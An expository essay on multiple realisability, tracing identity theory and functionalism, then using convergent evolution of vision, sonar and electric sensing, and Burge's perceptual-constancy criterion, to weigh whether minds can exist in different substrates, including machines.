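# Multiple realisability of perception and cognition: what convergent evolution shows about different substrates and artificial minds

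## The claim that one kind of mind can have different physical forms

Multiple realisability is the claim, in philosophy of mind and cognitive science, that different physical mechanisms can produce the same kind of mental state or process. A standard example, from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is memory. Humans remember using the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and bees using their mushroom bodies, which are built very differently. A silicon chip might one day do the same work. If all of these count as memory, then no single physical structure corresponds to memory in the way that H2O corresponds to water, where all water is H2O and all H2O is water.

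Philosophers call the mechanism that does the job of a mental kind its realiser. The substrate is the realiser's material, which can be described at the level of chemistry, cells, circuits or the whole brain. Multiple *realisation* means that a mental kind actually has two or more different realisers, while multiple *realisability* means only that it could.

Animals seem a natural place to test the claim, because vision, echolocation (finding things by the echoes of one's own calls) and electrolocation (finding them by disturbances in an electric field) each evolved more than once, in creatures with quite different bodies. What these cases could prove depends on exactly what the claim says, which is easiest to see by starting with the theory it was meant to refute.

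### Identity theory and Putnam's objection

Behaviourists had treated mental states as dispositions to behave, so that an itch is a temporary tendency to scratch. In 1956 the British philosopher U. T. Place, in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?*, accepted this for knowing, believing and wanting, but thought that pains, mental images and the way things look called for some inner process. Place proposed that this is a process in the brain, and offered the claim as a scientific hypothesis like "lightning is a motion of electric charges". The "is" works as it does in "his table is an old packing case". A visitor may know the table well without knowing that it is a packing case, because the two phrases differ in meaning even though they refer to the same object.

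J. J. C. Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, argued that sensations are strictly identical to brain processes, "nothing over and above" them, rather than correlated with them. You can correlate footprints with burglars, but you cannot correlate Bill Sikes the burglar with himself. Smart held this view for the sake of economy, unable to believe that physics would explain everything in the world except aches and after-images, which would then need peculiar laws of their own. One objection was that an illiterate peasant can describe aches while knowing nothing about the brain. Smart replied that the peasant can also talk about lightning while knowing nothing about electricity.

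Place saw that the remark about the table being a packing case concerns only one table, whereas "Consciousness is a process in the brain" covers every conscious state. Any creature with conscious states is therefore a possible counterexample.

*The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975; first published in 1967) argues that identity theory is logically coherent but unlikely to be true. For pain, the theory requires a physical-chemical state that the brains of mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be in (Putnam was certain that octopuses feel pain). Any extraterrestrial that feels pain must also be able to be in this state, and no physically possible creature that cannot feel pain may be able to be in it. Because the theory is meant to be general, its defenders must find such a physical state for every other psychological state too. A single psychological state shared by mammals and octopuses,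 such as hunger, would refute the theory if its physical correlate differed between them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* presents the argument with two premises. The first is that some mental kinds are multiply realisable by distinct physical kinds, and the second is that such a mental kind cannot be identical to any one of those physical kinds. It follows that some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind. The argument is valid, so its soundness depends on the premises, and Putnam offered very little evidence for the first, which is a biological claim. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that hunger would have a different physical basis in the octopus, but compared no actual brains. Putnam's paper even mentions a fact that counts against the premise. The eyes of octopuses and mammals developed from different kinds of cells but ended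 up, Putnam thought, with "virtually identical structures". Evolution might also always arrive at the same physical basis for pain, but Putnam called that an ambitious hypothesis and did not pursue it.

The philosopher David Lewis gave another reply in 1969. He pointed out that the claim "there is only one winning lottery number" is consistent with both 03 and 61 having won, if they won in different weeks. In the same way, pain might be one state in human nervous systems and another in mollusc nervous systems. This rescues a kind of identity theory, but it leaves unclear what human pain and octopus pain have in common that makes both of them pain.

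### Functionalism

Putnam's answer was that they share a functional state. According to functionalism, a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever fills that role. Pain, roughly, is the state that injury causes and that in turn causes distress, a wish for relief, and crying out or nursing the wound. Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* gives a more general formula: to be in a mental state is to be disposed to behave in certain ways and to enter certain other mental states, given one's sensory inputs and current mental states. Functionalism improves on behaviourism by including other mental states in the definition.

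Putnam's own version borrowed the idea of a machine table from the theory of computation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* gives the example of a table line on which a system in state 13 that receives input 7 produces output 32 and goes into state 3. Putnam allowed the transitions to be probabilistic. The table doesn't specify what state 13 consists of. A brain realises the table if it has states that lead to one another in the same pattern, and a circuit board could realise it in the same way.

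On this hypothesis, an organism that feels pain has a table of the right sort and a special set of inputs, normally signals of bodily damage, which rank very low in its preferences. Putnam added that an organism that feels pain cannot be divided into parts that each have such a table, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single organism in pain.

The main reason to prefer this to the brain-state theory is that we already pick out states like thirst by behaviour. Nobody would call an animal thirsty unless it sought drink and stopped when it had had enough, so any animal we count as thirsty will at least seem to have roughly the organisation that goes with thirst, while its chemistry could be almost anything. But Putnam admitted that the similarity is partly an artefact of how we identify these states. A great many species share thirst if we describe it loosely, but perhaps no two do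 if we describe it by the exact course of each bout of drinking. The grain of a kind or mechanism is how finely we describe it, and the same two animals can match at a coarse grain and differ at a fine one. Putnam later abandoned functionalism, partly because a single mental kind seemed able to occur in systems with different computational states, just as the earlier objection to the brain-state theory was that one mental kind could occur in different physical states.

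### Fodor and the other sciences

Jerry Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to every science other than basic physics. Many philosophers had assumed that the laws of these "special" sciences must eventually reduce to physical laws. Suppose that some special science has a law according to which events of kind S1 bring about events of kind S2. To reduce it, we need two bridge laws and a law of physics:

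- S1 ↔ P1
- S2 ↔ P2
- P1 → P2

Here P1 and P2 have to be natural kinds of physics, meaning kinds that figure in its laws.

Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, is about monetary exchanges. These can involve strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills or a signed cheque. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description that covered them all would be a long list joined by "or", and Fodor saw no prospect of such a list naming a kind in physics. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and a law that friction causes heat, but it is surely not a further law that sunlight or friction causes carbohydrate synthesis or heat.

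Fodor could hold this and remain a physicalist because of the difference between types and tokens. The string "1 1 2" contains three numeral tokens but only two numeral types. Fodor accepted that every particular event, such as a purchase or a pang of hunger, is a physical event, and denied only that every *kind* of event must be a physical kind.

Psychology was the case Fodor cared about most. In 1974 there were no firm data for more than a very rough match between types of psychological state and types of neurological state, and the nervous system might well achieve the same psychological end in many different ways. Fodor also thought it increasingly likely that automata could satisfy psychological predicates without satisfying any neurological ones, which would extend the claim beyond living tissue. If any automaton could do this, vast numbers could, because, as Putnam pointed out, equivalent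 automata can be built out of practically anything. Fodor offered this as a forecast and conceded that the whole matter was ultimately empirical.

### Marr's three levels

Calling two processes "the same" is not very informative until we know in what respect they are the same. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which we have to understand any information-processing device, and explained them with a supermarket cash register.

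The top level is the problem that the device solves, and why that is the right problem. The register adds, because buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the bill, paying for two piles separately should come to the same total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Those conditions are enough to define addition. The middle level is the algorithm and the way it represents numbers. The register might use decimal digits, adding from the right and carrying whenever a column exceeds nine. The bottom level is the physical mechanism, which in an electronic register consists of wires and transistors. A child who adds the same prices on paper may be following the same algorithm with an entirely different mechanism. A register that worked in binary would solve the same problem with a different algorithm.

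Marr thought that the computations behind perception depend more on the problem than on the hardware, and compared studying only neurons to understand perception with studying only feathers to understand bird flight. But the problem, the method and the hardware do constrain one another somewhat. A brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, whereas a conventional computer has about as many connections as gates, so methods that run many operations at once suit the brain much better. Marr also found it inconceivable that all seeing animals use the same representations, given how differently they use their eyes. Two animals may therefore face the same problem but solve it very differently, and only studying them can show whether they do.

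### Three lineages with large brains

The animals that matter most here are vertebrates, arthropods (insects, spiders, crustaceans and their relatives) and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, which are molluscs). Arthropods and cephalopods are protostomes, while vertebrates are deuterostomes. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* places the split between these two branches of the animal kingdom before the Cambrian period, more than about 540 million years ago. An octopus is therefore more closely related to a beetle than to a fish. The octopus brain encircles the oesophagus, and *The Cephalopod Large Brain Enigma* counts 25 major lobes in it.

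The last common ancestor of the three groups had no complex brain, though biologists disagree about whether it had a simple one. *Phylogenetic tracing of midbrain-specific regulatory sequences suggests single origin of eubilaterian brains* supports a simple brain, reporting a set of DNA sequences that control midbrain development in both arthropods and vertebrates. The full set turned up only in animals from the lineage that has brains, not in sponges, comb jellies or sea anemones. However, Faltine-Gonzalez, Havrilak and Layden (2023), in *The brain regulatory program predates central nervous system evolution*, found that the genetic programme that lays out the brain from front to back also lays out the nerve net of a sea anemone, which has no brain. Shared patterning genes are therefore not enough to show that two brains descend from one.

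It is even less likely that the common ancestor had a brain divided into three parts like a fly's. According to *Analyses of nervous system patterning genes in the tardigrade Hypsibius exemplaris*, even the much later common ancestor of arthropods and velvet worms probably had a one-part brain. *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* notes that the common ancestor of molluscs and vertebrates also lacked an eye that could form an image.

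### Perception, cognition and experience

An animal *perceives* when it uses its senses to pick up information about the things around it. *Cognition* is what it then does with that information, such as remembering, learning, comparing or deciding. Conscious experience is different from both, and its usual definition comes from Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). On that definition, an organism has conscious experience if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself.

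Most bats find their way by sonar, which lets them judge distance, size, shape, motion and texture about as precisely as we do by sight. Nagel regarded this as plainly a form of perception. Biologists can study the calls, the echoes and the bat's brain, and it seems they could in principle find out how it all works. Nagel asked a separate question, which was what it is like for the bat. If I imagine hanging upside down in an attic by day and catching insects in my mouth at dusk, I learn at most what it would be like for *me* to live like a bat.

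The older debate did not always keep these things apart. Place and Smart were writing about sensations, and Putnam's main example, pain, is a sensation as well. Sonar, object recognition and memory can be studied through behaviour and nerve recordings without anyone first deciding whether there is something it is like to have them. Nagel held, moreover, that one could ascribe functional states to robots that behaved like people and experienced nothing. (Perhaps such robots are impossible, Nagel added in a footnote, but one could not discover that just by analysing the concept of experience.)

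### The argument from animal senses to machine minds

With these distinctions in hand, the case for minds in other substrates can take the following form.

1. Mind-like perception can be specified by what it does. (Mind-like perception is sensing that presents located objects with lasting properties in a single scene, as opposed to a mere reaction to a stimulus.)
2. It evolved independently more than once.
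3. The independent cases use relevantly different mechanisms.
4. So it is multiply realisable in living tissue.
5. The range of realisers extends to non-living materials.
6. A machine that realised it would have a mind, perhaps with experience.

The opening premise is functionalism about perception, which raises the question of how finely to specify a function, since more animals will meet a loose specification than a strict one. The next two premises are claims about biology, and one could be true without the other. If there are only a few workable ways to see or echolocate, evolution may have arrived at the same one repeatedly, as Putnam supposed it had with the eye. The origins would then be independent, but the mechanisms would not be different. The word "relevantly" is also needed, since any two brains differ in some way and only some differences can count.

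The fourth step follows from the first three. The fifth does not follow from the fourth, because every animal in the sample is made of living cells. It needs separate support, of the kind Fodor hoped to get from automata. The last step makes two claims, that a machine could have experiences and that it could have a mind in the sense of perceiving and thinking. Nagel's unfeeling robots are a difficulty for the first claim but leave the second open.

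## Convergent evolution: when two origins count as independent

The argument's second step is that mind-like perception evolved independently more than once. "Independently" needs care because any two animals share an ancestor, and whatever both kept from that ancestor evolved only once. Octopuses and humans, for example, could have evolved their eyes separately and still build them with genes inherited from the same ancient worm.

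### Homology, convergence and parallelism

Biologists call a similarity between two species a homology when both inherited it from a common ancestor, as with the bones of a human arm and a bat's wing. They call it a convergence when it evolved separately from different starting mechanisms. *Convergent evolution as natural experiment* (Powell and Mariscal, 2015) gives the example of ears. Insects have evolved an ear with a vibrating drum more than 20 times, on their bodies, wings or legs. Vertebrates evolved a similar ear with very different developmental machinery.

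Parallelism is similarity that evolved separately but through the same inherited genes or developmental machinery. Sticklebacks in isolated glacial lakes have repeatedly lost pelvic armour, and each time natural selection switched off the same gene, *Pitx1*, which controls the growth of the pelvic fins. Biologists speak of deep homology when very distantly related animals build separately evolved structures with the same ancient developmental genes.

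Definitions of convergence differ. On the standard one, a shared trait is convergent if the lineages did not inherit it continuously from their common ancestor, so the sticklebacks qualify. A minority of authors also require that the lineages did not inherit the machinery that produces the trait, which rules the sticklebacks out. The label also depends on how the trait is described. The wings of bats and birds are homologous as forelimbs but convergent as wings.

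The stricter definition matters if we want to treat each origin as a separate trial. If two students give the same exam answer, that is some evidence that the answer is right, but the evidence is much weaker if they revised from the same notes.

### Gould's tape of life

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life, like a tape, to some early point and letting it play again with small changes. The most important version of this thought experiment starts in the Cambrian, when most of the main animal body plans appeared. The Burgess Shale, a fossil bed in the Canadian Rockies, preserves many strange animals from that time. Gould thought that no biologist alive then could have predicted which groups would survive, because survival had little to do with merit. He expected a replay to produce a quite different animal kingdom, and thought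 a human mind would probably not appear even in a thousand replays.

In *Convergent minds*, Powell, Mikhalevich and Clayton list other such turning points. The lobe-finned fish that gave rise to four-legged animals might have died out, and if a meteor had not wiped out the large dinosaurs, mammals might never have taken their place.

Gould also needed a reason why early accidents would have lasting effects. Rachell Powell, who published the 2015 paper and a later book as Russell Powell, explained it in January 2026 on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast *Mindscape*. The later steps of an embryo's development depend on the earlier ones. Once evolution has built a complicated animal on the early steps, changing them disrupts everything that follows, so the body plan becomes fixed. The body plans that happened to survive the Cambrian then limit what evolution can do.

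Powell and Mariscal call Gould's view the radical contingency thesis. An outcome is merely contingent if it depends on something that might not have happened, however likely that thing was. Life on Earth may be merely contingent on nucleic acids, since asteroid impacts seem to produce them readily. An outcome is *radically* contingent if it depends on events that would hardly ever recur in other possible histories. The thesis is therefore about how often an outcome would occur across possible histories, and it could be true even if the events that led to the outcome were predictable.

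Gould accepted that physics shapes living things, and he would have expected streamlined swimmers wherever large animals live in water. His thesis concerns finer details, such as whether the swimmer has a backbone.

### Repetition as a natural experiment

We know of only one history of life, and we cannot rerun it. Convergence seems to offer a way round this, because separate lineages that evolve similar forms can be treated as smaller repeats of the same experiment. The biologists Simon Conway Morris and George McGhee compiled long lists of such cases as evidence against Gould's view that evolution would turn out very differently if it were rerun.

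Powell and Mariscal accept that convergences can serve as natural experiments, in which researchers compare cases that already differ in the relevant way instead of creating the difference themselves. But such an experiment is a poor test of Gould's thesis if the cases share the inherited developmental machinery that Gould thought was responsible for repetition.

Caribbean lizards of the genus *Anolis* show why origins on separate islands may not be fully independent. On island after island, they have evolved the same set of specialised forms, each suited to a particular habitat. The biologists who studied them took this as evidence against Gould, but the lizards started out with almost the same genes and developed in the same way. Gould had predicted this kind of repetition, citing crustaceans that repeatedly evolved feeding appendages from front walking legs through the same developmental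 pathways.

Powell and Mariscal therefore distinguish "true convergence" from "Gouldian repetition", in which selection acts on inherited machinery that could easily have been otherwise. Counting repetitions is not enough to tell the two apart. Insects and spiders have evolved to mimic ants more than 70 times, but if ants themselves were a fluke, those 70 cases are not evidence of what would evolve in a world without ants. Plants have evolved vessels for carrying water far fewer times than they have evolved flowers suited to beetles, yet the vessels are much better evidence, because the physics of moving water is the same everywhere.

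They grade each case on three scales. *Specificity* is how much detail the cases share, so blubber is a more specific trait than insulation. *Independence* is how little inherited machinery the cases have in common. *Scope* is how widespread the conditions are in which the trait would evolve. The best evidence against Gould scores highly on all three. Evolutionary distance is a rough guide to independence, but deep homology makes it unreliable. The better method is to disable particular genes in the laboratory and see what each one does.

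Specificity also matters for multiple realisation, but here a resemblance can be too close. If two lineages evolved exactly the same mechanism, that would count strongly against Gould but would not be a case of multiple realisation. Powell and Mariscal make a related point about hearing. If hearing is defined as any specialised ability to detect vibrations and use them to guide behaviour, it will probably evolve in far more evolutionary histories than a drum-like ear would, because so many structures could provide it.

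### Pax6 and the eye

Image-forming eyes are the strongest case that Powell and Mariscal discuss. Camera-like eyes have evolved in vertebrates, arthropods, molluscs, cnidarians (the group that includes jellyfish) and some single-celled organisms. Light is everywhere, the laws of optics do not vary, and the lenses of different lineages are made of many different proteins.

However, every known animal eye depends on certain shared developmental genes. The most famous is *Pax6*, which starts eye development in animals as different as flies and mice. In *Induction of ectopic eyes by targeted expression of the eyeless gene in Drosophila* (1995), Halder, Callaerts and Gehring activated the fruit fly's version of this gene in parts of the larva where it is normally inactive, and the adult flies had eyes on their legs, wings and antennae. The mouse version also worked, but it produced compound fly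 eyes, not mouse eyes.

Flies and mice inherited *Pax6*, a gene that triggers eye development, but the instructions for the kind of eye are elsewhere in the genome. Powell and Mariscal conclude that *Pax6* does not constrain the features that complex eyes share, such as the arrangement of cornea, lens and retina. The common ancestor of flies and mice probably had no complex eye, so those arrangements evolved separately in each lineage.

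The light-sensitive cells are harder to dismiss as evidence against independent origins. There is a growing consensus that the common ancestor of all bilaterians, the animals with a left and a right side, had both main types. *Paleontological Tests* (2007) uses this against the whole argument from convergence. It argues that by the time eyes evolved, life had spent about 3.5 billion years as a single lineage and had developed the chemistry for detecting light, so later animals had a limited number of existing chemical switches to modify.

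Powell and Mariscal reply that something can evolve once without being a fluke. The pigment in these cells responds so well to single particles of light that they think it might evolve again, though they leave open whether it would. They claim more firmly that complex eyes are a repeatable outcome once light-sensitive cells exist. The second step of the argument from animal senses needs only this claim, because it requires separate origins for image-forming eyes but not for the cells that detect light.

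### Prestin and echolocation

Bats and toothed whales, such as dolphins, both find things by sonar. Their last common ancestor was a mammal, so they inherited the same kind of inner ear, including a protein called prestin. Prestin sits in the ear's outer hair cells and changes shape with the voltage across the cell. This makes the cell lengthen and shorten in time with a sound, which amplifies the sound. Mammals need prestin to hear high pitches.

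Li and colleagues (2010), in *The hearing gene Prestin unites echolocating bats and whales*, built an evolutionary tree from the protein prestin alone. The tree grouped dolphins with echolocating bats, although dolphins are much more closely related to cows. This happened because the bats and dolphins had separately evolved some of the same replacements among prestin's amino acids, the units that make up a protein. Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Parallel sites implicate functional convergence of the hearing gene prestin among echolocating mammals*, tested the protein in cells. They found that one replacement, at the seventh position, accounted for a change in prestin's electrical behaviour that all the echolocating mammals shared.

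So both lineages inherited the protein, but the replacements were new. At the level of the gene this is parallelism, since the same part changed in the same way in both lineages. The discovery also raised the question of how many other genes had changed in parallel. Parker and colleagues (2013), in *Genome-wide signatures of convergent evolution in echolocating mammals*, compared 2,326 genes in 22 mammals and reported signs of convergence in nearly 200, including some linked to hearing and deafness.

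Two reanalyses in 2015 overturned most of that result. Proteins use only twenty amino acids, and many positions tolerate just a few of them, so any two lineages will sometimes make the same replacement by chance. Thomas and Hahn, in *Determining the null model for detecting adaptive convergence from genomic data*, and Zou and Zhang, in *No genome-wide protein sequence convergence for echolocation*, tested whether echolocators match one another more often than they match other mammals, and found that in general they do not. Zou and Zhang found no excess of matches among the hearing genes either.

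The evidence for convergence in prestin withstands this criticism better than that for the other genes, because it also includes laboratory tests of what the amino acid replacements do. The failure of the genome-wide claim helps the argument for multiple realisation by removing a reason to think that bats and whales evolved sonar through the same changes across the genome, but it doesn't show that their mechanisms are very different.

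### A sodium channel in electric fish

Two groups of fish, the mormyroids of Africa and the gymnotiforms of South America, generate weak electric fields and sense how nearby objects distort them. In nearly all of these fish, the electric organ develops from muscle. Muscle cells fire when sodium enters through channels in their membranes, and the cells of the electric organ also use sodium channels to produce their discharge.

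An ancestor of the teleosts, the group that includes most living fish, duplicated its entire genome, so its descendants had two copies of the gene for the muscle's sodium channel. *Sodium channel genes and the evolution of diversity in communication signals of electric fishes* (Zakon et al., 2006) reports that both groups of electric fish stopped using one of the copies in muscle and used it in the electric organ instead. Because the other copy still worked in muscle, this one could change without paralysing the fish.

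Arnegard and colleagues (2010), in *Old gene duplication facilitates origin and diversification of an innovative communication system—twice*, found that the gene duplicated more than 100 million years before either group had an electric organ. Expression of the spare copy shifted to the new organ, and the copy began to change quickly, at about the time each organ evolved. In both groups, the changes fell in the same regions of the channel.

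Both groups of fish inherited the muscle and the spare gene, but the organ, the gene's new role and its later mutations arose separately in each. This looks very much like a Gouldian repetition, because a single accident in a shared ancestor made it easier for both groups to evolve the organ. The gene also contributes to only half of the sense, since it helps to produce the field but not to detect distortions in it.

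Vision in vertebrates, octopuses and insects is a better test of independence than echolocation or the electric sense. Bats and whales are both mammals, and the two groups of electric fish are both teleosts, so each pair inherited the same general brain plan before evolving the new sense.

### Powell's case that minds recur

Powell's book *Contingency and Convergence* (2020) extends the argument from eyes to minds. The argument, as outlined in a grant summary published by the Templeton Foundation, starts from the claim that physics allows only a few ways of forming an image of one's surroundings, and that evolution has found several of them repeatedly. *Theoretical Implications of Convergent Evolution*, Powell's 2015 project summary, identifies these senses as vision, echolocation and electrolocation. Powell then connects them to complex behaviour, cognition and consciousness. The book concludes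 that if complex many-celled life is common in the universe, intelligent and sentient species probably are too.

On the podcast, Powell said there is strong evidence for separate origins of brains and active bodies in arthropods, vertebrates and cephalopods, in each case linked to vision. She found bees the most astounding example. There is evidence that they can learn an abstract rule such as "choose the one that is the same" with shapes and then apply it to smells. Powell also thinks bees perceive a unified scene containing objects with properties, much as we do.

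Cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps and improves on earlier innovations, is the exception. Only humans have it in a strong form, and even they had language, cooperation and roughly modern anatomy for perhaps hundreds of thousands of years before it took off. For most of that time they were few and affected their surroundings no more than other social carnivores did. Powell thinks that dozens of adaptations had to come together, and suspects that this is why we have seen no sign of technological species elsewhere. This inference is weaker than the one about eyes, because a single example might mean that cumulative culture is rare or only that we were the first to develop it.

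Powell calls it the "bundling fallacy" to assume that traits found together on Earth must occur together elsewhere. The aliens in the film *Arrival* are intelligent and have a body plan something like an octopus's. On Powell's view, intelligence might well recur, but there is no reason to expect it to come with the same body.

### Why our own case proves so little

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does not by itself show that it evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, describe two possible worlds. In one, most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the other, only one in 10^1000 does. Every civilisation in either world would find that evolution had produced its ancestors. Because of this observation selection effect, we cannot tell from our own existence which world we live in.

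Repeated origins of a trait largely avoid observational selection effects, because we could have existed without the repeats. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) states that only steps off our own ancestral line can be evidence that such steps are probable, and suggests looking at what octopuses have evolved since their line split from ours.

Suppose a lineage with a simple nervous system has a probability *p* of evolving a complex brain, and *N* lineages besides our own had the chance. We were bound to find a complex brain in our own lineage whatever *p* is, but we should expect about *Np* others. If *N* is a few dozen, the number of other main branches of the animal kingdom, and *p* is one in a billion, that number is practically zero. But at least two other lineages, arthropods and cephalopods, evolved complex brains.

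Convergent evolution tells us only about what happened after the lineages split. According to lecture slides from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, the existence of octopuses, crows and other clever animals rules out a very improbable step to their level of intelligence much after the Cambrian. But their nervous systems share an older origin. If evolving a nervous system was the improbable step, octopuses and humans both inherited the result.

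Powell's own account complicates the evidence from arthropods. Powell thinks that arthropod predators with good eyes set off an arms race in the Cambrian, before vertebrates had much of a brain. If vertebrates grew large brains partly because of those predators, our existence may have depended on arthropods having brains, and we might have been bound to find arthropods with brains. Cephalopods are cleaner evidence, since it is harder to see how our ancestors needed them.

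### Objections to Powell's argument

A critical reviewer of the book accuses Powell of ignoring contrary evidence and other plausible views of life's history at several key points, and of mixing science with speculation in a story about how minds *might* come to be common. The reviewer also finds the argument centred on humans, because it looks for humanlike abilities throughout nature and then treats culture as what sets us apart.

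The charge of human-centredness is only partly fair. Mikhalevich (2023), in *Wonderful Mind*, argues that convergence and Gould's contingency together count against the idea that evolution progresses towards humans, though Mikhalevich has written with Powell, so this defence is not independent. Powell told Carroll that humans are probably no smarter than dolphins, and that traits should be defined by what they do, not by how humans do them. Defining an eye by the human mechanism, for example, would imply that octopuses cannot see.

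But defining a trait by its function does not settle which functions to look for. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, argue that researchers take their list of mental abilities from human psychology and then search for them in other species. Some call crows "feathered apes", for example, treating apes as the standard for comparison. They also doubt that thinking can be separated from the sensing and moving that different bodies require. If it can't, we should expect more divergence between minds than Powell expects.

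The second criticism applies less to Powell than to many others, because the book's argument starts from the senses and active bodies. The first does apply to the claim about bees, because Powell starts from the unified scene of objects that humans perceive and asks whether other animals perceive one too. Starting from the human case doesn't make the answer wrong, but it is then important to specify the ability by a task that an animal could fail.

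The complaint about speculation applies most strongly to Powell's conclusions about other planets, which depend on how likely nervous systems and many-celled life were to evolve. The claim that image-forming eyes evolved separately in several lineages on Earth doesn't depend on those probabilities.

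## Mind-like perception: what it takes beyond detecting a stimulus

The argument from animal senses starts from the claim that we can specify mind-like perception by what it does. Almost every living thing reacts to something, so the specification must be strict enough to exclude some of them. Plants grow towards light, for example, but nobody thinks they see it. Several stages separate a plant from an animal that sees, and they are easiest to distinguish in vision.

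### From detecting light to seeing objects

The least a creature can do with light is detect it, and a single pigment that changes chemically when light strikes it is enough for the creature to respond to dawn or a passing shadow.

Locating a light source takes slightly more than detecting light. *Function and Evolutionary Origin of Unicellular Camera-Type Eye Structure* defines an eye simply as a light receptor with pigment shielding it on one side. The pigment blocks light from that side, so the organism can locate the source by turning. Some flatworms and algae do this with a single cell that contains both the light-sensitive pigment and the shading pigment.

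Such a creature can steer by light but cannot form an image. An image requires many receptors that receive light from different directions, so that the creature can detect a dark patch on the left and a bright one above at the same time.

Even an image is only a pattern on the animal's own body. The pattern changes when the animal moves its head or a cloud covers the sun, though the things in front of it stay the same. An animal perceives objects when it can represent a thing as keeping its size, shape or colour through such changes, an ability psychologists call perceptual constancy. It may then combine what it perceives into one scene, where each colour belongs to a particular shape and each object lies at some distance and direction from the animal's body.

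### Recovering size from an angle

Size constancy is the easiest kind to work through. Suppose that an object of width *S* faces an animal at distance *D* and takes up an angle *θ* in its field of view. Then:

*S* = 2*D* tan(*θ*/2)

A mug 8 cm wide and half a metre away takes up about 9.1 degrees of an animal's visual field. A bowl 16 cm wide at one metre takes up the same angle, so the animal cannot tell from the angle alone which one it is looking at. At one metre, the mug takes up only about 4.6 degrees. To see it as 8 cm wide at both distances, the animal needs to estimate the mug's distance from another source, such as the difference between the views from its two eyes. For a given angle, size is proportional to distance, so an animal that overestimates the distance by 10 per cent will also overestimate the size by 10 per cent.

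The Ames room illusion depends on this. The room looks rectangular through a peephole, but one back corner is much further away than the other. Viewers take the corners to be equally distant, so a person standing in the far one looks tiny.

The formula also suggests a test for size constancy. We could reward an animal for choosing an 8 cm disc over a 16 cm disc at the same distance, then move the larger disc back until both take up the same angle. An animal that had only learned to choose the smaller angle would have no basis for choosing, while an animal with size constancy should still choose the 8 cm disc.

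### Burge's criterion

The philosopher Tyler Burge proposed in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that constancy marks the start of perception. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge contrasts perception with sensory registration, which can be explained wholly or largely by what stimulates the body's surface. Many different arrangements of objects could stimulate the same receptors in the retina. The visual system settles on one of them through automatic processes that the animal neither controls nor knows about. These processes follow principles, but Burge thinks the system no more represents the principles than the solar system represents Kepler's laws.

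Perception, unlike the mere registration of information, can be accurate or mistaken. Someone looking into the Ames room misperceives how tall a person is, and psychologists need the idea of a mistake to explain this. Calling a thermostat "mistaken" about the temperature would add nothing to the physical explanation. In *Some Remarks on Perceptual Constancies*, Burge (2017) makes the same distinction and says that all animals and even plants can register information.

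According to Burge (2014), in *Perception*, the simplest animals known to have constancies are certain arthropods, so on this criterion representational minds begin with them. Burge holds that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for perception. People with blindsight, for example, respond to things they report not seeing, and their responses show constancies.

### Whether constancy is too easy or too hard

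One objection is that a constancy can be very simple. Burge's own evidence includes bumblebees, which seem to achieve some colour constancy in the retina with almost no processing. A phone camera does something similar when it corrects a photograph for yellow lamplight. If a bare response to light isn't perception, it is hard to see why adding a mechanism that cancels out one kind of variation would make it perception.

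The philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan would put the line elsewhere, or have no sharp line. They hold that a sensory state is in error when it fails to perform its biological function, so even an amoeba's response to light could be in error. Burge replies that an inaccurate state can still be useful. A predator detector that goes off too often misrepresents what is there, but the false alarms might benefit the animal by making it stronger and more agile. This is a good reason not to define accuracy as usefulness, but it doesn't address the phone camera, which has colour constancy but no biological functions.

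P. F. Strawson demanded far more than constancy. He held that singling out an object requires general principles about what makes something the same body over time, which would mean that infants and most animals cannot perceive objects at all. Burge replies that thinkers can apply such principles only because perception has already picked out things for them to think about. This seems right for the present purpose, since psychologists can explain how a mammal sees a thing's shape without supposing that the animal has a theory of bodies.

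Constancy may also be too demanding a requirement for perception. The reviewer complains that Burge's case depends too heavily on vision and neglects what is distinctive about the other senses. An animal can smell that food is near without detecting any shape, or often any definite place, that it could represent as constant. Burge himself calls constancies "certainly sufficient" for perception but only conjectures that they are necessary.

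The argument about multiple realisation concerns the perception of located objects with lasting properties in a single scene, so it does not depend on where perception in general begins. Colour correction in a retina provides none of these features by itself. Constancy is therefore one of several things to test for.

### Umwelt and the single scene

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the German word *Umwelt*, roughly "surrounding world", for the world as a particular animal senses it. His best-known example is the tick, which waits on a twig until it smells butyric acid from a mammal's skin, drops, and then uses warmth and touch to find a place to feed. The tick perceives nothing else about the mammal. *Animal Worlds After Uexküll*, a review of Ed Yong's book on animal senses, applies the idea to creatures from scallops to manatees, whose senses give each of them a different perceptual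 world.

Powell uses "Umwelt" more narrowly than Uexküll, to mean a unified field of objects that matter to the animal. A tick has an Umwelt in Uexküll's sense but not in Powell's, because three signals that set off three actions in turn don't make up a unified field.

MacIver (2011), in *Why Did Consciousness Evolve, and How Can We Modify It, Pt. II*, gives a physical reason why vision, echolocation and electrolocation are the senses that provide such a field. Hearing and smell can work over great distances (a male moth can find a female up to 10 km away), but they detect only things that give off sound or odour. An animal that hears a screech learns nothing about the silent boulders in between, so following the sound is like the children's game of hot and cold. Sunlight, a bat's call and a fish's electric field reach every object nearby, including those that give off nothing themselves.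 Only senses that work this way can give a detailed, point-by-point view of the surroundings.

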